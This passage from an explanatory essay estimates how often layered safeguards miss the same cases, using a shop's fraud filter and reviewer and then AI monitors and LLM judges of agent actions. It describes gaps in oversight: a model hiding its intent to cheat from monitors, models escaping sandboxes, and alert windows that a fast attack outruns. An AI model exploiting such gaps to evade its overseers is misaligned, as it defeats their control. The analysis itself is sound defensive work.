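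Estimated dependence between two operator actions was lower when the actions used different parts of the display, as Swain and Guttmann's guideline about closeness would suggest. But it was higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking, perhaps because operators often diagnose a problem and act on the diagnosis as parts of one job. If so, a reviewer who does a different kind of work from the filter isn't necessarily independent of it.

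In a newer method from the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts consider how the first failure changes the situation in which people perform the next task. An analyst first identifies the relationships between two failures and decides whether they are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For cases in between, the analyst does a quick screening or a fuller analysis and raises the probability of the next failure to reflect the changed circumstances. At the shop, when the filter misses a fraud, the reviewer sees the word "harmless" and no warning. The analyst would have to judge how much harder that makes it to notice the fraud. This is still a judgement, but a reader can see which circumstance it depends on and disagree with it.

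### Event trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the paths that end in harm. If both layers depend on the same condition, the analyst adds a branch for that condition before the branches for either layer.

Swain and Guttmann use a probability tree to model a technician who calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. They estimate a 1% chance that the technician sets up the equipment wrongly, which makes the first instrument appear to need adjusting, and the technician adjusts it. When the second also appears wrong, they estimate a 90% chance that the technician becomes suspicious and finds the mistake. Otherwise, the technician adjusts the second and third as well. The probability that all three instruments end up wrong is therefore 0.01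 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If the errors were independent, with a 1% chance on each instrument, it would be one in a million.

The analysis then adds a branch for the size of the error. A large error is much more likely to arouse suspicion, so if half of the wrong set-ups cause large errors, the probability falls from 0.001 to about 0.0005.

The earlier example with normal and bad periods at the shop is also an event tree, and it gives 14 joint misses in 1,000. Unlike a beta factor, it shows which condition is responsible, so the shop can act on that condition. But the tree includes only conditions the analyst has thought of, and the layers are treated as independent within each branch.

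An analyst can allow for other, unknown causes by adding some dependence inside the branches. With low dependence in both normal and bad periods, joint misses at the shop rise from 14 to about 16. However, the analyst risks counting the same cause twice. If the tree already has a branch for busy weekends, they are no longer a reason to choose a higher level of dependence within that branch.

### Numbers based on judgement

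The methods give these answers for the shop:

| Method and assumption | Joint misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| LOPA, reviewer counts as independent | 5 |
| THERP, low dependence | 7 |
| Beta factor of 0.1 | 11 |
| THERP, moderate dependence | 11 |
| Event tree with normal and bad periods | 14 |
| THERP, high dependence | 27.5 |
| LOPA, reviewer gets no credit | 50 |

The beta factor and THERP's moderate level agree only by coincidence. Neither number comes from observations of filters and reviewers, so their agreement is not evidence that the figure of 11 is right.

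The main criticism of these methods is that their most important parameters rest on judgement. An analyst who wants a low answer can choose low dependence, defend the choice with a few plausible sentences, and report 0.7% as if it had been measured. Even two honest analysts could choose moderate and high dependence for the same reviewer, and their estimates would differ by a factor of more than two.

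Defenders can answer that leaving the parameter out is itself a judgement that dependence is zero, which usually has less support than any other value. Some nuclear analysts also set a fixed minimum for the combined probability of several human errors, because a very small product may only mean that they have overlooked a connection between the errors.

The reply is right that a guess of 11 is better than a calculation of 5 that rests on an assumption almost nobody believes, but the guess still isn't accurate enough for every decision. It is often more useful to ask how much dependence the shop can tolerate. If the shop can accept 20 joint misses a year, the reviewer may miss at most 40% of the cases the filter missed. The formula for d then gives (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.90, or one third. The shop doesn't have to know the exact value of d, but it needs evidence that dependence is below one third.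 A vague assurance that the layers are "mostly independent" isn't enough, because THERP's moderate level of dependence would be acceptable and its high level would not.

### Safety cases for AI

AI developers have started to borrow the safety case, another tool from these industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. A safety case that relies on several safeguards needs some account of how often they fail together.

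OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) sets out early guidelines for training the company's most advanced models. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that both AI agents and people check the training data. They also recommend a live monitor that misses few harmful actions (high recall) and an alert system that contacts a person on call and automatically pauses the training run.

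High recall describes only one layer, and the newspaper's account doesn't estimate how often the monitor and the person would miss the same action. The automatic pause is valuable because it doesn't depend on how quickly the person responds, but an action the monitor misses will trigger neither a pause nor an alert.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". Dependence here means reliance, and a company can rely less on each safeguard by adding more, even if they all tend to fail on the same cases. OpenAI also says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage of a model's development, and that an internal safety group may review the decision. Judging the combination is the right approach, but it is unclear from these public descriptions whether OpenAI estimates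 a joint failure rate when it does so.

*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an OpenAI monitoring system that shows why the connection between layers matters. Classifiers monitor a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research teams.

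Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifiers miss 5% of harmful actions, the investigators wrongly clear 10% of those they receive, and the teams wrongly clear 10% of the rest. Treating the three as independent layers that each see every action would give a joint miss rate of 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.05%. But each stage sees only what the previous one passes on, and a mistake at any stage lets the action through:

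P(action gets through) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 23%

The later stages reduce false alarms, as the shop's reviewer did when clearing flagged cases, but they can't catch what the classifiers miss. Under LOPA, the whole chain would count as one layer. That doesn't make the system a bad design, since nobody could read everything the models produce, and OpenAI also relies on other protections. There is a stronger case for crediting sandboxes as a separate layer, because they restrict what a model can reach even when no alert goes off.

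The default on timeout is also cautious. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Thirty minutes would satisfy LOPA's 20-minute rule of thumb only if the harm took more than 30 minutes to happen. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an activity could continue for an hour before the teams have to pause it, and a ten-minute attack would be over by then.

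Separate layers can still share some causes of failure. OpenAI explains that a model which writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. If the intention is missing from the record, automated investigators and any people working from the same record all lose that evidence. A more capable model may also be better at both avoiding detection and escaping from a sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out, which tests the containment against this threat more directly than separate estimates for each barrier would.

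Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give a way to make assumptions about dependence explicit. They describe an assurance case, a broader form of the safety case, as a hierarchy of claims, each supported by an argument and evidence. Developers can take more or less "credit" for differences between AI components, and the design and evidence should reflect how much they take. A developer who wants credit for both a filter and a reviewer would have to include their degree of dependence as a separate claim, with evidence that others could challenge.

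## Measuring whether layers fail together

An analyst who has to guess how strongly the filter and the reviewer depend on each other could estimate almost any number of joint misses between 5 and 50. The shop can narrow that range by testing both layers on the same harmful cases and recording which ones each layer misses.

Evidence that two layers are organisationally separate can't replace that record. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying software, defines independence between builders and checkers as technical, managerial and financial. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, and so miss the same errors.

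### Three measures from one table

In the earlier example with 900 easy and 100 hard cases, the record comes down to four counts.

| | Reviewer misses | Reviewer catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Filter catches | 77 | 873 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The coupling ratio divides the observed joint miss rate by the rate that independence predicts:

coupling ratio = 0.023 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 4.6

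A ratio of 1 means the layers fail independently. The ratio also equals the reviewer's miss rate on the filter's misses divided by the reviewer's overall miss rate, 46% / 10%. Ghanem proposes the same measure for pairs of AI models in which one writes software and the other checks it for flaws.

The ratio is easy to interpret, but its maximum depends on the miss rates. The shop's filter missed 50 cases, so the two layers can't have missed more than 50 of the same cases, and their ratio can't exceed 10. If the reviewer missed half of all harmful cases, the ratio couldn't exceed 2, even if the reviewer caught none of the filter's misses.

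The φ (phi) correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes, here whether each layer missed a case. If pF and pR are the two miss rates:

φ = (P(both miss) − pF × pR) / √(pF(1 − pF) × pR(1 − pR)) = 0.018 / 0.065 = 0.28

Independence gives 0. But φ can reach 1 only if the two layers miss exactly the same cases, which requires equal miss rates. Otherwise its upper limit, with p1 as the lower miss rate and p2 as the higher, is:

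φmax = √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1)))

For the shop, the highest possible value is 0.69, so 0.28 is 40% of it. This percentage measures how far the joint misses have moved from the 5 expected under independence towards the 50 expected under complete overlap, which here is 18 out of a possible 45. It also equals d, the degree of dependence in the formula behind THERP's five levels, which analysts otherwise have to choose by judgement. The shop could accept at most 20 joint misses, which requires d to be no more than one third, so the pair fails at 40%.

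Chenglin Yang, in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent layers:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates) = ln 0.023 / ln 0.0707 = 1.4

If two independent layers each missed 7.07% of cases, 0.5% of cases would get past both. At the shop, 2.3% get past both layers, about the same protection as 1.4 independent layers would give.

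| Joint misses in 1,000 | Coupling ratio | φ | Share of highest φ | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (independence) | 1 | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 23 | 4.6 | 0.28 | 40% | 1.4 |
| 50 (complete overlap) | 10 | 0.69 | 100% | 1.13 |

When the misses overlap completely, the number of layers is at its minimum, which is 1.13 rather than 1 because the filter's miss rate is lower than the geometric mean of the two miss rates. This minimum rises as the two miss rates move apart, so the number of layers means little unless we also know the minimum.

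### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang applied these measures to five layers that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. One layer was the set of text-matching rules described earlier, and the other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, and misses were counted only among the 560 that were harmful enough to block. The table compares two pairs of layers, using coupling ratios and φ values calculated from the published counts.

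| | Rules and one judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Observed joint miss rate | 1.3% (7 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Coupling ratio | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| φ | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2.06 | 1.32 |

The second judge caught about half of what the first one missed, but an independent judge would have caught nine tenths. Any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with any one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek judge, which Yang tested on 431 of the harmful actions, shared misses with the other judges about as strongly as the three Anthropic judges did with each other.

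A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed but a new layer caught. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 such actions and a fourth judge caught 22, although their miss rates were similar. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had let through. These rules mostly covered actions that the judges already recognised, much as training the shop's reviewer on easy cases barely reduced joint misses. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught 9 that got past three judges.

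The near-zero correlation between rules and judges does not establish that they are independent. To test for independence, Yang used odds ratios, which compare the odds that a judge misses an action when the rules missed it with the odds when they caught it. An odds ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang decided to accept anything from 0.5 to 2 as close enough. The 90% intervals for the four judges were:

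- 0.31 to 10.02
- 0.56 to 2.32
- 0.37 to 1.79
- 0.36 to 1.35

None of them fits inside the range, so the data are compatible with independence and also with a fair amount of dependence.

A second test, which required φ to be below 0.30, shows why the upper limit matters. All four pairs of rules and judge passed, but so did the pair of OpenAI and Anthropic judges, whose misses were clearly related. Yang therefore rejected the test. Given the published miss rates, φ for those two judges could not exceed about 0.27, so they could not have failed.

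The actions are another reason for caution. The developers had tuned the rules on 300 of the 1,119 actions and added rules after seeing some of another 630. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in those two groups but 53% of those in the remaining collection. On Yang's harder set, a collection of risky commands from another team, the rules and a judge were only 43% to 49% of the way from complete overlap to independence, and pairs of judges were 11% to 19% of the way.

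Much of the overlap on that collection came from commands that were hard for every layer. In the main test, Yang tried to calculate how much of the judges' overlap also came from difficulty. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, then checked how much overlap remained among actions with similar scores. When the score used only the other judges, difficulty explained 53.9% or 61.8% of the extra joint misses, depending on how Yang defined a miss. Adding the rules to the score lowered those figures to 31.8% and 48.1%. The data don't show which score is right, so the remaining overlap could come from weaknesses the judges share or from difficulty the scores didn't measure.

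The model used as a layer can change during a test. Yang requested one version of an Anthropic judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, usually without notice. The older version supplied 79% of that judge's verdicts on harmful actions in the collection that was hardest for the rules, compared with 32% in the one used for tuning. When Yang repeated the test with model versions held constant, individual miss rates changed a lot, but the gap between rule–judge pairs and judge–judge pairs remained.

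### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

The layers could also return "review", meaning that a person should decide. The OpenAI judge returned it for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, more often than any other layer. Yang's study had no human reviewer to decide these cases, so Yang calculated every result twice, once counting "review" as a catch and once as a miss.

| Result for the OpenAI judge | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
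|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions it adds to the three other judges | 21 | 13 |

Yang counts these four among five conclusions that the choice of definition reversed. In the fifth, the stack of rules and a judge did significantly better than the stack of two judges in 6 of 12 tests under the first definition and in all 12 under the second. "Reversed" is a strong word for some of these changes, but all of them made the judge that asked for help most often look better.

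If every case that a filter refers to a human reviewer counts as a catch, the miss rate is accurate only if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Under that rule, a filter that referred every case would have a miss rate of zero without detecting anything. Counting referrals as misses is right only if nobody reads them or the reviewer approves them all.

With a real reviewer, the OpenAI judge's result would lie between 1.4% and 9.8%. If the reviewer missed 10% of the referred actions, about 13 of the 560 (2.3%) would get through. If referrals were as hard as the cases the shop's filter misses, and the reviewer missed 46% of them, about 30 (5.3%) would get through. The shop can measure the reviewer's miss rate on referrals by recording them separately and following each one to the final decision.

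### Shared errors among language models

Failures can be highly correlated for reasons other than the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used an automated attack designed to get 100 kinds of harmful answer from a language model. They ran it separately against each of seven safeguards and recorded which attempts succeeded. For pairs that didn't include the one strong safeguard, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65. But φ between two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard averaged 0.62.

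Most of that correlation existed without any safeguard, because some harmful answers are easier to get from the model than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average φ fell from 0.59 to 0.17. They also gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts. Two of the filters had a φ of exactly 1 with each other and with the unprotected model, but only because neither filter blocked anything.

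Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied panels of language models that vote. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges:

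effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more similar judges could never make the panel worth more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

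Effective votes measure how much information a vote contains, while multiplication-equivalent layers measure how rarely every layer misses. For the shop's two layers, with a φ of 0.28, the formulas give 1.6 effective votes and 1.4 multiplication-equivalent layers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Similarly, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This held when only models from different developers were compared, and hard questions did not seem to explain it. Kohli also describes a study of more than 350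 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some tests.

A judge may also be lenient towards models that make the same mistakes as it does. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. If the shop's agent and filter are similar models, the filter may therefore accept the agent's mistakes as correct.

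These studies cover several generations of models, and most of their tasks were exam questions or sentence comparisons. They are good evidence against assuming that two language models fail independently, but their correlations may not apply to fraud checks. None of them measures how often a model and a human reviewer fail on the same cases.

### Comparing human and machine errors

Researchers in computer vision have a measure for that comparison. Goel and colleagues describe error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It starts from the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong, then subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

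error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the shop's harmful cases, the two layers are both right on 873 and both wrong on 23, so they agree on 89.6%. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to agree on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, so error consistency is (0.896 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.26. The correction for expected agreement is necessary because two accurate layers agree on most cases even if their errors are unrelated. According to Goel and colleagues, a 2021 follow-up found early signs that image classifiers trained on more data make more human-like mistakes.

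Recognising objects in pictures is very different from judging refunds. Two sets of results from earlier sections are more relevant, because they show which harmful cases a program and people each missed. The first covers breast cancers in Norway, counting any cancer below the AI's highest score as a miss. The second comes from the Claude Code experiment, in which paid testers saw dangerous commands.

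| | Breast cancers in Norway | Dangerous commands in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,254 | 1,053 |
| Program missed | 252 (20%) | 116 (11%) |
| People missed | 305 (24%) | 910 (86%) |
| Both missed | 183 | 110 |
| Both missed, if independent | 61 | 100 |
| Coupling ratio | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| φ | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Share of highest φ | 64% | 62% |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers (minimum) | 1.28 (1.06) | 1.92 (1.88) |

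Both pairs are more than 60% of the way from independence to complete overlap, although the ratio or φ alone would suggest that the radiologists and the AI are strongly dependent and the testers and the filter nearly independent. Even complete overlap would have given the testers and the filter a ratio of only 1.16. The 1.92 layers are only slightly above the minimum of 1.88. If each tester counts as a separate observation, dependence this strong would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

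Only the Claude Code experiment concerns a safeguard on AI actions. For the reasons given earlier, neither result is a good estimate for the shop, but both make it unsafe to assume that the layers fail independently.

Kohli's data give some reason to hope that human reviewers can catch mistakes that models share. The nine models still shared many errors on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and sorting the questions by human disagreement explained only 7% of the model panel's shortfall. Kohli also estimates that a panel of people has about twice as many effective votes as the models. But the correct answer was whatever most people said, so mistakes that most people made were not counted. A shop that used its reviewers' majority opinion to decide which refunds were fraudulent would miss their shared mistakes in the same way.

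### How many cases a test needs

Joint misses are rare if the layers work well, so estimating their rate takes many cases. Suppose the shop tests both layers on 600 harmful cases and they fail independently, with a joint miss rate of 0.5%. It should expect about three joint misses. If it finds exactly three, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.1% to 1.5%, so the coupling ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9. That result would rule out the 2.3% from the example with easy and hard cases, but not 1%, which is twice the rate expected under independence. The shop would need roughly 2,000 harmful cases to have a better than 80% chance of telling 1% from 0.5%.

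Finding no joint misses is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a test with no joint misses rules out only rates above roughly 3/n. For 600 cases that is 0.5%, the rate expected if the layers fail independently. Finding no joint misses in 600 cases would therefore barely support the shop's original estimate. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 cases without a joint miss.

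The studies of AI layers have the same problem. In Yang's test, seven harmful actions got past both the rules and one judge, which is compatible with a joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. None of the 129 harmful actions in the collection used to tune the rules got past both the rules and any single judge, but that rules out only joint miss rates above about 2.3%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their attack on a model that resisted it better, only about 15 of 100 attempts succeeded. The φ between two runs without a safeguard was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. After a third run, the average fell to 0.30 and the apparent result disappeared.

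The shop can learn more from the same amount of human work by choosing which cases the reviewer reads. Running the filter costs almost nothing, and only the cases it misses can become joint misses. Suppose the shop runs 4,000 harmful test cases through the filter, which misses 200. The shop mixes those 200 with harmless cases and some harmful ones the filter caught, so the reviewer can't guess the answer. If the reviewer misses 20 of the 200, the 95% interval for that rate is about 6% to 15%, which puts the joint miss rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.8%. This range is much narrower than the shop would get by having the reviewer read 600 unselected harmful cases. The difficult part is finding 4,000 realistic harmful cases to test.

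A test that hides the filter's label from the reviewer measures whether the same items are difficult for both. To measure the joint miss rate in daily work, the shop has to show the reviewer the label and allow only the usual time.

### Misses that leave no record

The shop's ordinary records can't replace a special test, because a harmful refund that both layers miss looks like any other approved refund. If the filter blocks what it flags and the reviewer reads the rest, the records in the easy-and-hard example show 950 harmful cases that the filter blocked and 27 that the reviewer caught, but don't identify the 23 that both missed. The shop would conclude that the filter missed 27 of 977 harmful cases, or 2.8%, and that the reviewer caught all 27.

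Having the reviewer read every case before seeing the label would fill in more of the table, but not the 23. Ecologists estimate how many animals they have never caught from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and the same method seems to suit two layers:

estimated joint misses = (caught only by the reviewer × caught only by the filter) / caught by both = 27 × 77 / 873 = 2.4

The true number is 23. The method fails because it assumes that the two layers are independent, and the shop was trying to find out whether they are. The fourth count can't be calculated from the other three without separate evidence about it.

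Complaints provide some of that evidence. A customer whose account was taken over will probably write in, perhaps weeks later, but nobody complains about receiving a refund they weren't owed. A shop that relied on complaints would therefore learn almost nothing about the improper refunds that both layers missed. Breast screening has better evidence because cancers that the radiologists and the AI both miss are often diagnosed later, which is why the Norwegian data can include them.

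Seeded cases are harmful cases that the shop creates and slips into the normal flow of work. Since the shop knows which cases are seeded, it can fill in all four counts. It has to stop their payments at the last step. It should also spread the cases over ordinary days, including busy ones, because a reviewer who notices a sudden run of fraud will check more carefully.

The weakness of invented test cases is that the shop's staff tend to invent frauds they already know how to recognise. Test designers can also remove hard cases by accident. For Yang's most difficult collection, a person checked the labels of 224 actions, and the 31 actions whose original labels the person disputed were dropped. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes some of the actions that a filter and a reviewer would both get wrong.

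The mix of cases also changes the result. If half of the shop's seeded cases were hard instead of a tenth, both layers would miss 11.3% of all seeded cases, and the coupling ratio would be 1.8. In real work, the same filter and reviewer have a joint miss rate of 2.3% and a coupling ratio of 4.6. The shop should therefore calculate the joint miss rate for each kind of case and weight the rates by how common each kind is in practice.

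To learn how common joint misses are, and to discover frauds that nobody thought of seeding, the shop has to audit real cases that both layers passed. If either layer can stop a case, about 97,000 proposals a year go through, including the 23 joint misses. Auditing 1,000 of these at random each year would find a joint miss about once every four years. The shop would have to audit about 42,000 to expect to find ten.

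The shop can do better by sampling suspicious groups more heavily. Suppose half of the joint misses involve accounts whose details changed in the previous week, and these accounts make up 5% of the approved proposals. Auditing half of that group, about 2,400 proposals, would find around six joint misses, ten times as many as a random sample of the same size. Because the shop checked half of the group, it can double that count to estimate the group's total. It still needs a random sample of the other 95% to estimate the joint misses there.

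The auditor also needs better evidence than the reviewer had. Someone who reads the same summary will probably approve the same frauds. An auditor who phones the customer, or waits a month to see whether the card company disputes the payment, can find frauds that neither layer had the information to detect.

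## Making human review more independent, and what it costs

Hiding the filter's label is a simple way to stop the reviewer from copying it. But the shop's filter catches 95% of harmful proposals and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless ones, so the label is good evidence and withholding it seems wasteful.

### Should the reviewer ignore useful information?

This objection has three premises:

1. The filter's label is evidence about whether a case is harmful.
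2. A reviewer who wants to make the best decision should use all the evidence available.
3. A reviewer who uses the label will repeat some of the filter's mistakes.

If all three are true, the best reviewer isn't independent of the filter, and a shop that insists on independence will get worse decisions.

The first premise holds for the shop. Of the 2,950 proposals the filter flags, 950 (32%) are harmful, compared with 50 (0.05%) of the 98,050 it passes.

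Bayes' rule supports the second and third. Suppose the reviewer notices something odd that is 200 times as likely in a harmful proposal as in a harmless one. Without the label, the odds of harm start at 1 to 100 and rise to 2 to 1, so the reviewer should reject the proposal. With the label showing that the filter passed it, the odds start at about 1 to 1,960 and rise only to about 1 to 10. The reviewer should now approve it unless a wrong approval is at least ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. Some of the proposals approved this way will be frauds that the reviewer would have caught without the label, even though the reasoning was correct.

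However, this calculation assumes that the label and the reviewer's own evidence are independent, given that the case is harmful or harmless. If a familiar email address reassured both the filter and the reviewer, the label partly repeats what the reviewer already knows. Rosbach and colleagues mention a similar condition for numerical estimates. Giving advice half the weight is generally rational if the advice is independent of your own estimate, though people typically move only about 30% of the way towards it. For two equally accurate estimates whose errors have correlation r:

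error variance of the average = error variance of one estimate × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging halves the variance if r is 0 but reduces it by only a tenth if r is 0.8. The label's usefulness is therefore a reason to keep the reviewer's first judgement separate from it.

The table shows what the shop would learn if the filter and the reviewer judged every case separately and their errors were independent.

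| Filter | Reviewer | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Rejects | 855 | 20 | 98% |
| Flags | Approves | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| Passes | Rejects | 45 | 980 | 4.4% |
| Passes | Approves | 5 | 97,020 | 0.005% |

To make the best decision on each case, somebody should look again at the 3,100 cases of disagreement, 140 of which are harmful. At five minutes each, that takes about 260 hours a year. If the reviewer copied 30% of the labels, as in the earlier example, 930 of those disagreements would disappear, and nobody would look again at the 42 harmful cases among them.

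If the shop instead wants the fewest joint misses and either layer can stop a case, the label is less useful. The filter has already blocked everything it flagged, so every case that depends on the reviewer has the same label, and the label can't help tell them apart. It only indicates that fraud is rare among them, which is a reason to be more lenient. Leniency would reduce false alarms but increase joint misses.

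The objection is right that independence isn't an end in itself. If only the reviewer can stop a case and nobody has time for a second look, showing the reviewer a more accurate filter's label may be better. Otherwise, the shop usually gains by collecting the two judgements separately and then combining them.

### Recording a judgement first

The shop could reduce automation bias by having its reviewer record a verdict before seeing the label. Hard cases would still be hard, so at best this would reduce joint misses to the level that shared difficulty causes.

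In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs. They analysed the answers of 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used a cognitive forcing function, a design meant to make people think before accepting advice. They either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

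| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing also reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong, and forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forcing. People may therefore have missed some good advice while resisting more bad advice. They also rated the forcing designs as more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence about the specific effect of judging first.

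In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge more accurately before seeing an AI's assessment than after. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, a fictitious AI contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen it.

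The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Of these, 43.2% then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. After seeing the AI's assessment, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right on all three misleading cases, compared with 29.5% of the others.

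In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's error on the last case, while another 67 settled on a medium probability of guilt, which counted as wrong. A reviewer who is similarly unsure but can only approve or reject may approve. Letting the shop's reviewer hold doubtful cases for a colleague could prevent misses.

Experts may react differently. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and the other eleven saw the output from the start. The eight changed their minds on only 70 of 10,560 findings. They reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the other group.

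On findings with relatively clear answers, radiologists who judged first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups. The experiment was small, and Fogliato and colleagues counted results as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%. The experiment also gives little evidence that judging first reduces omissions, the errors that matter most for joint misses. When the AI flagged nothing, the radiologists who judged first reported a finding 8% of the time and the others 7%, but the difference was not significant.

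Agudo's participants lost most of the benefit of judging first when they saw the wrong assessment, whereas Fogliato's radiologists rarely reconsidered, even when the AI could have corrected them. The shop can guard against both problems by stopping the payment, or sending it to a colleague, when the reviewer rejects a proposal before seeing the label. The reviewer shouldn't be able to withdraw that rejection alone. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that an outside auditor or a committee examine disagreements between the person and the AI.

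Ghanem predicts that the coupling ratio between a reviewer and a machine will be higher if the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first. None of these three experiments measured that ratio, so the prediction is still untested.

Judging first didn't measurably slow the radiologists, who took about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups. But their times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. Those who judged first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. At the shop, if a 30-second wait made every review 30 seconds longer, the reviewer would be busy more than 90% of the time, and the average time in the queue would grow from three and a half minutes to more than 20.

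There is little evidence that telling reviewers to be careful works, although it would take fewer resources. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who reported that training and instructions did little to prevent automation bias.

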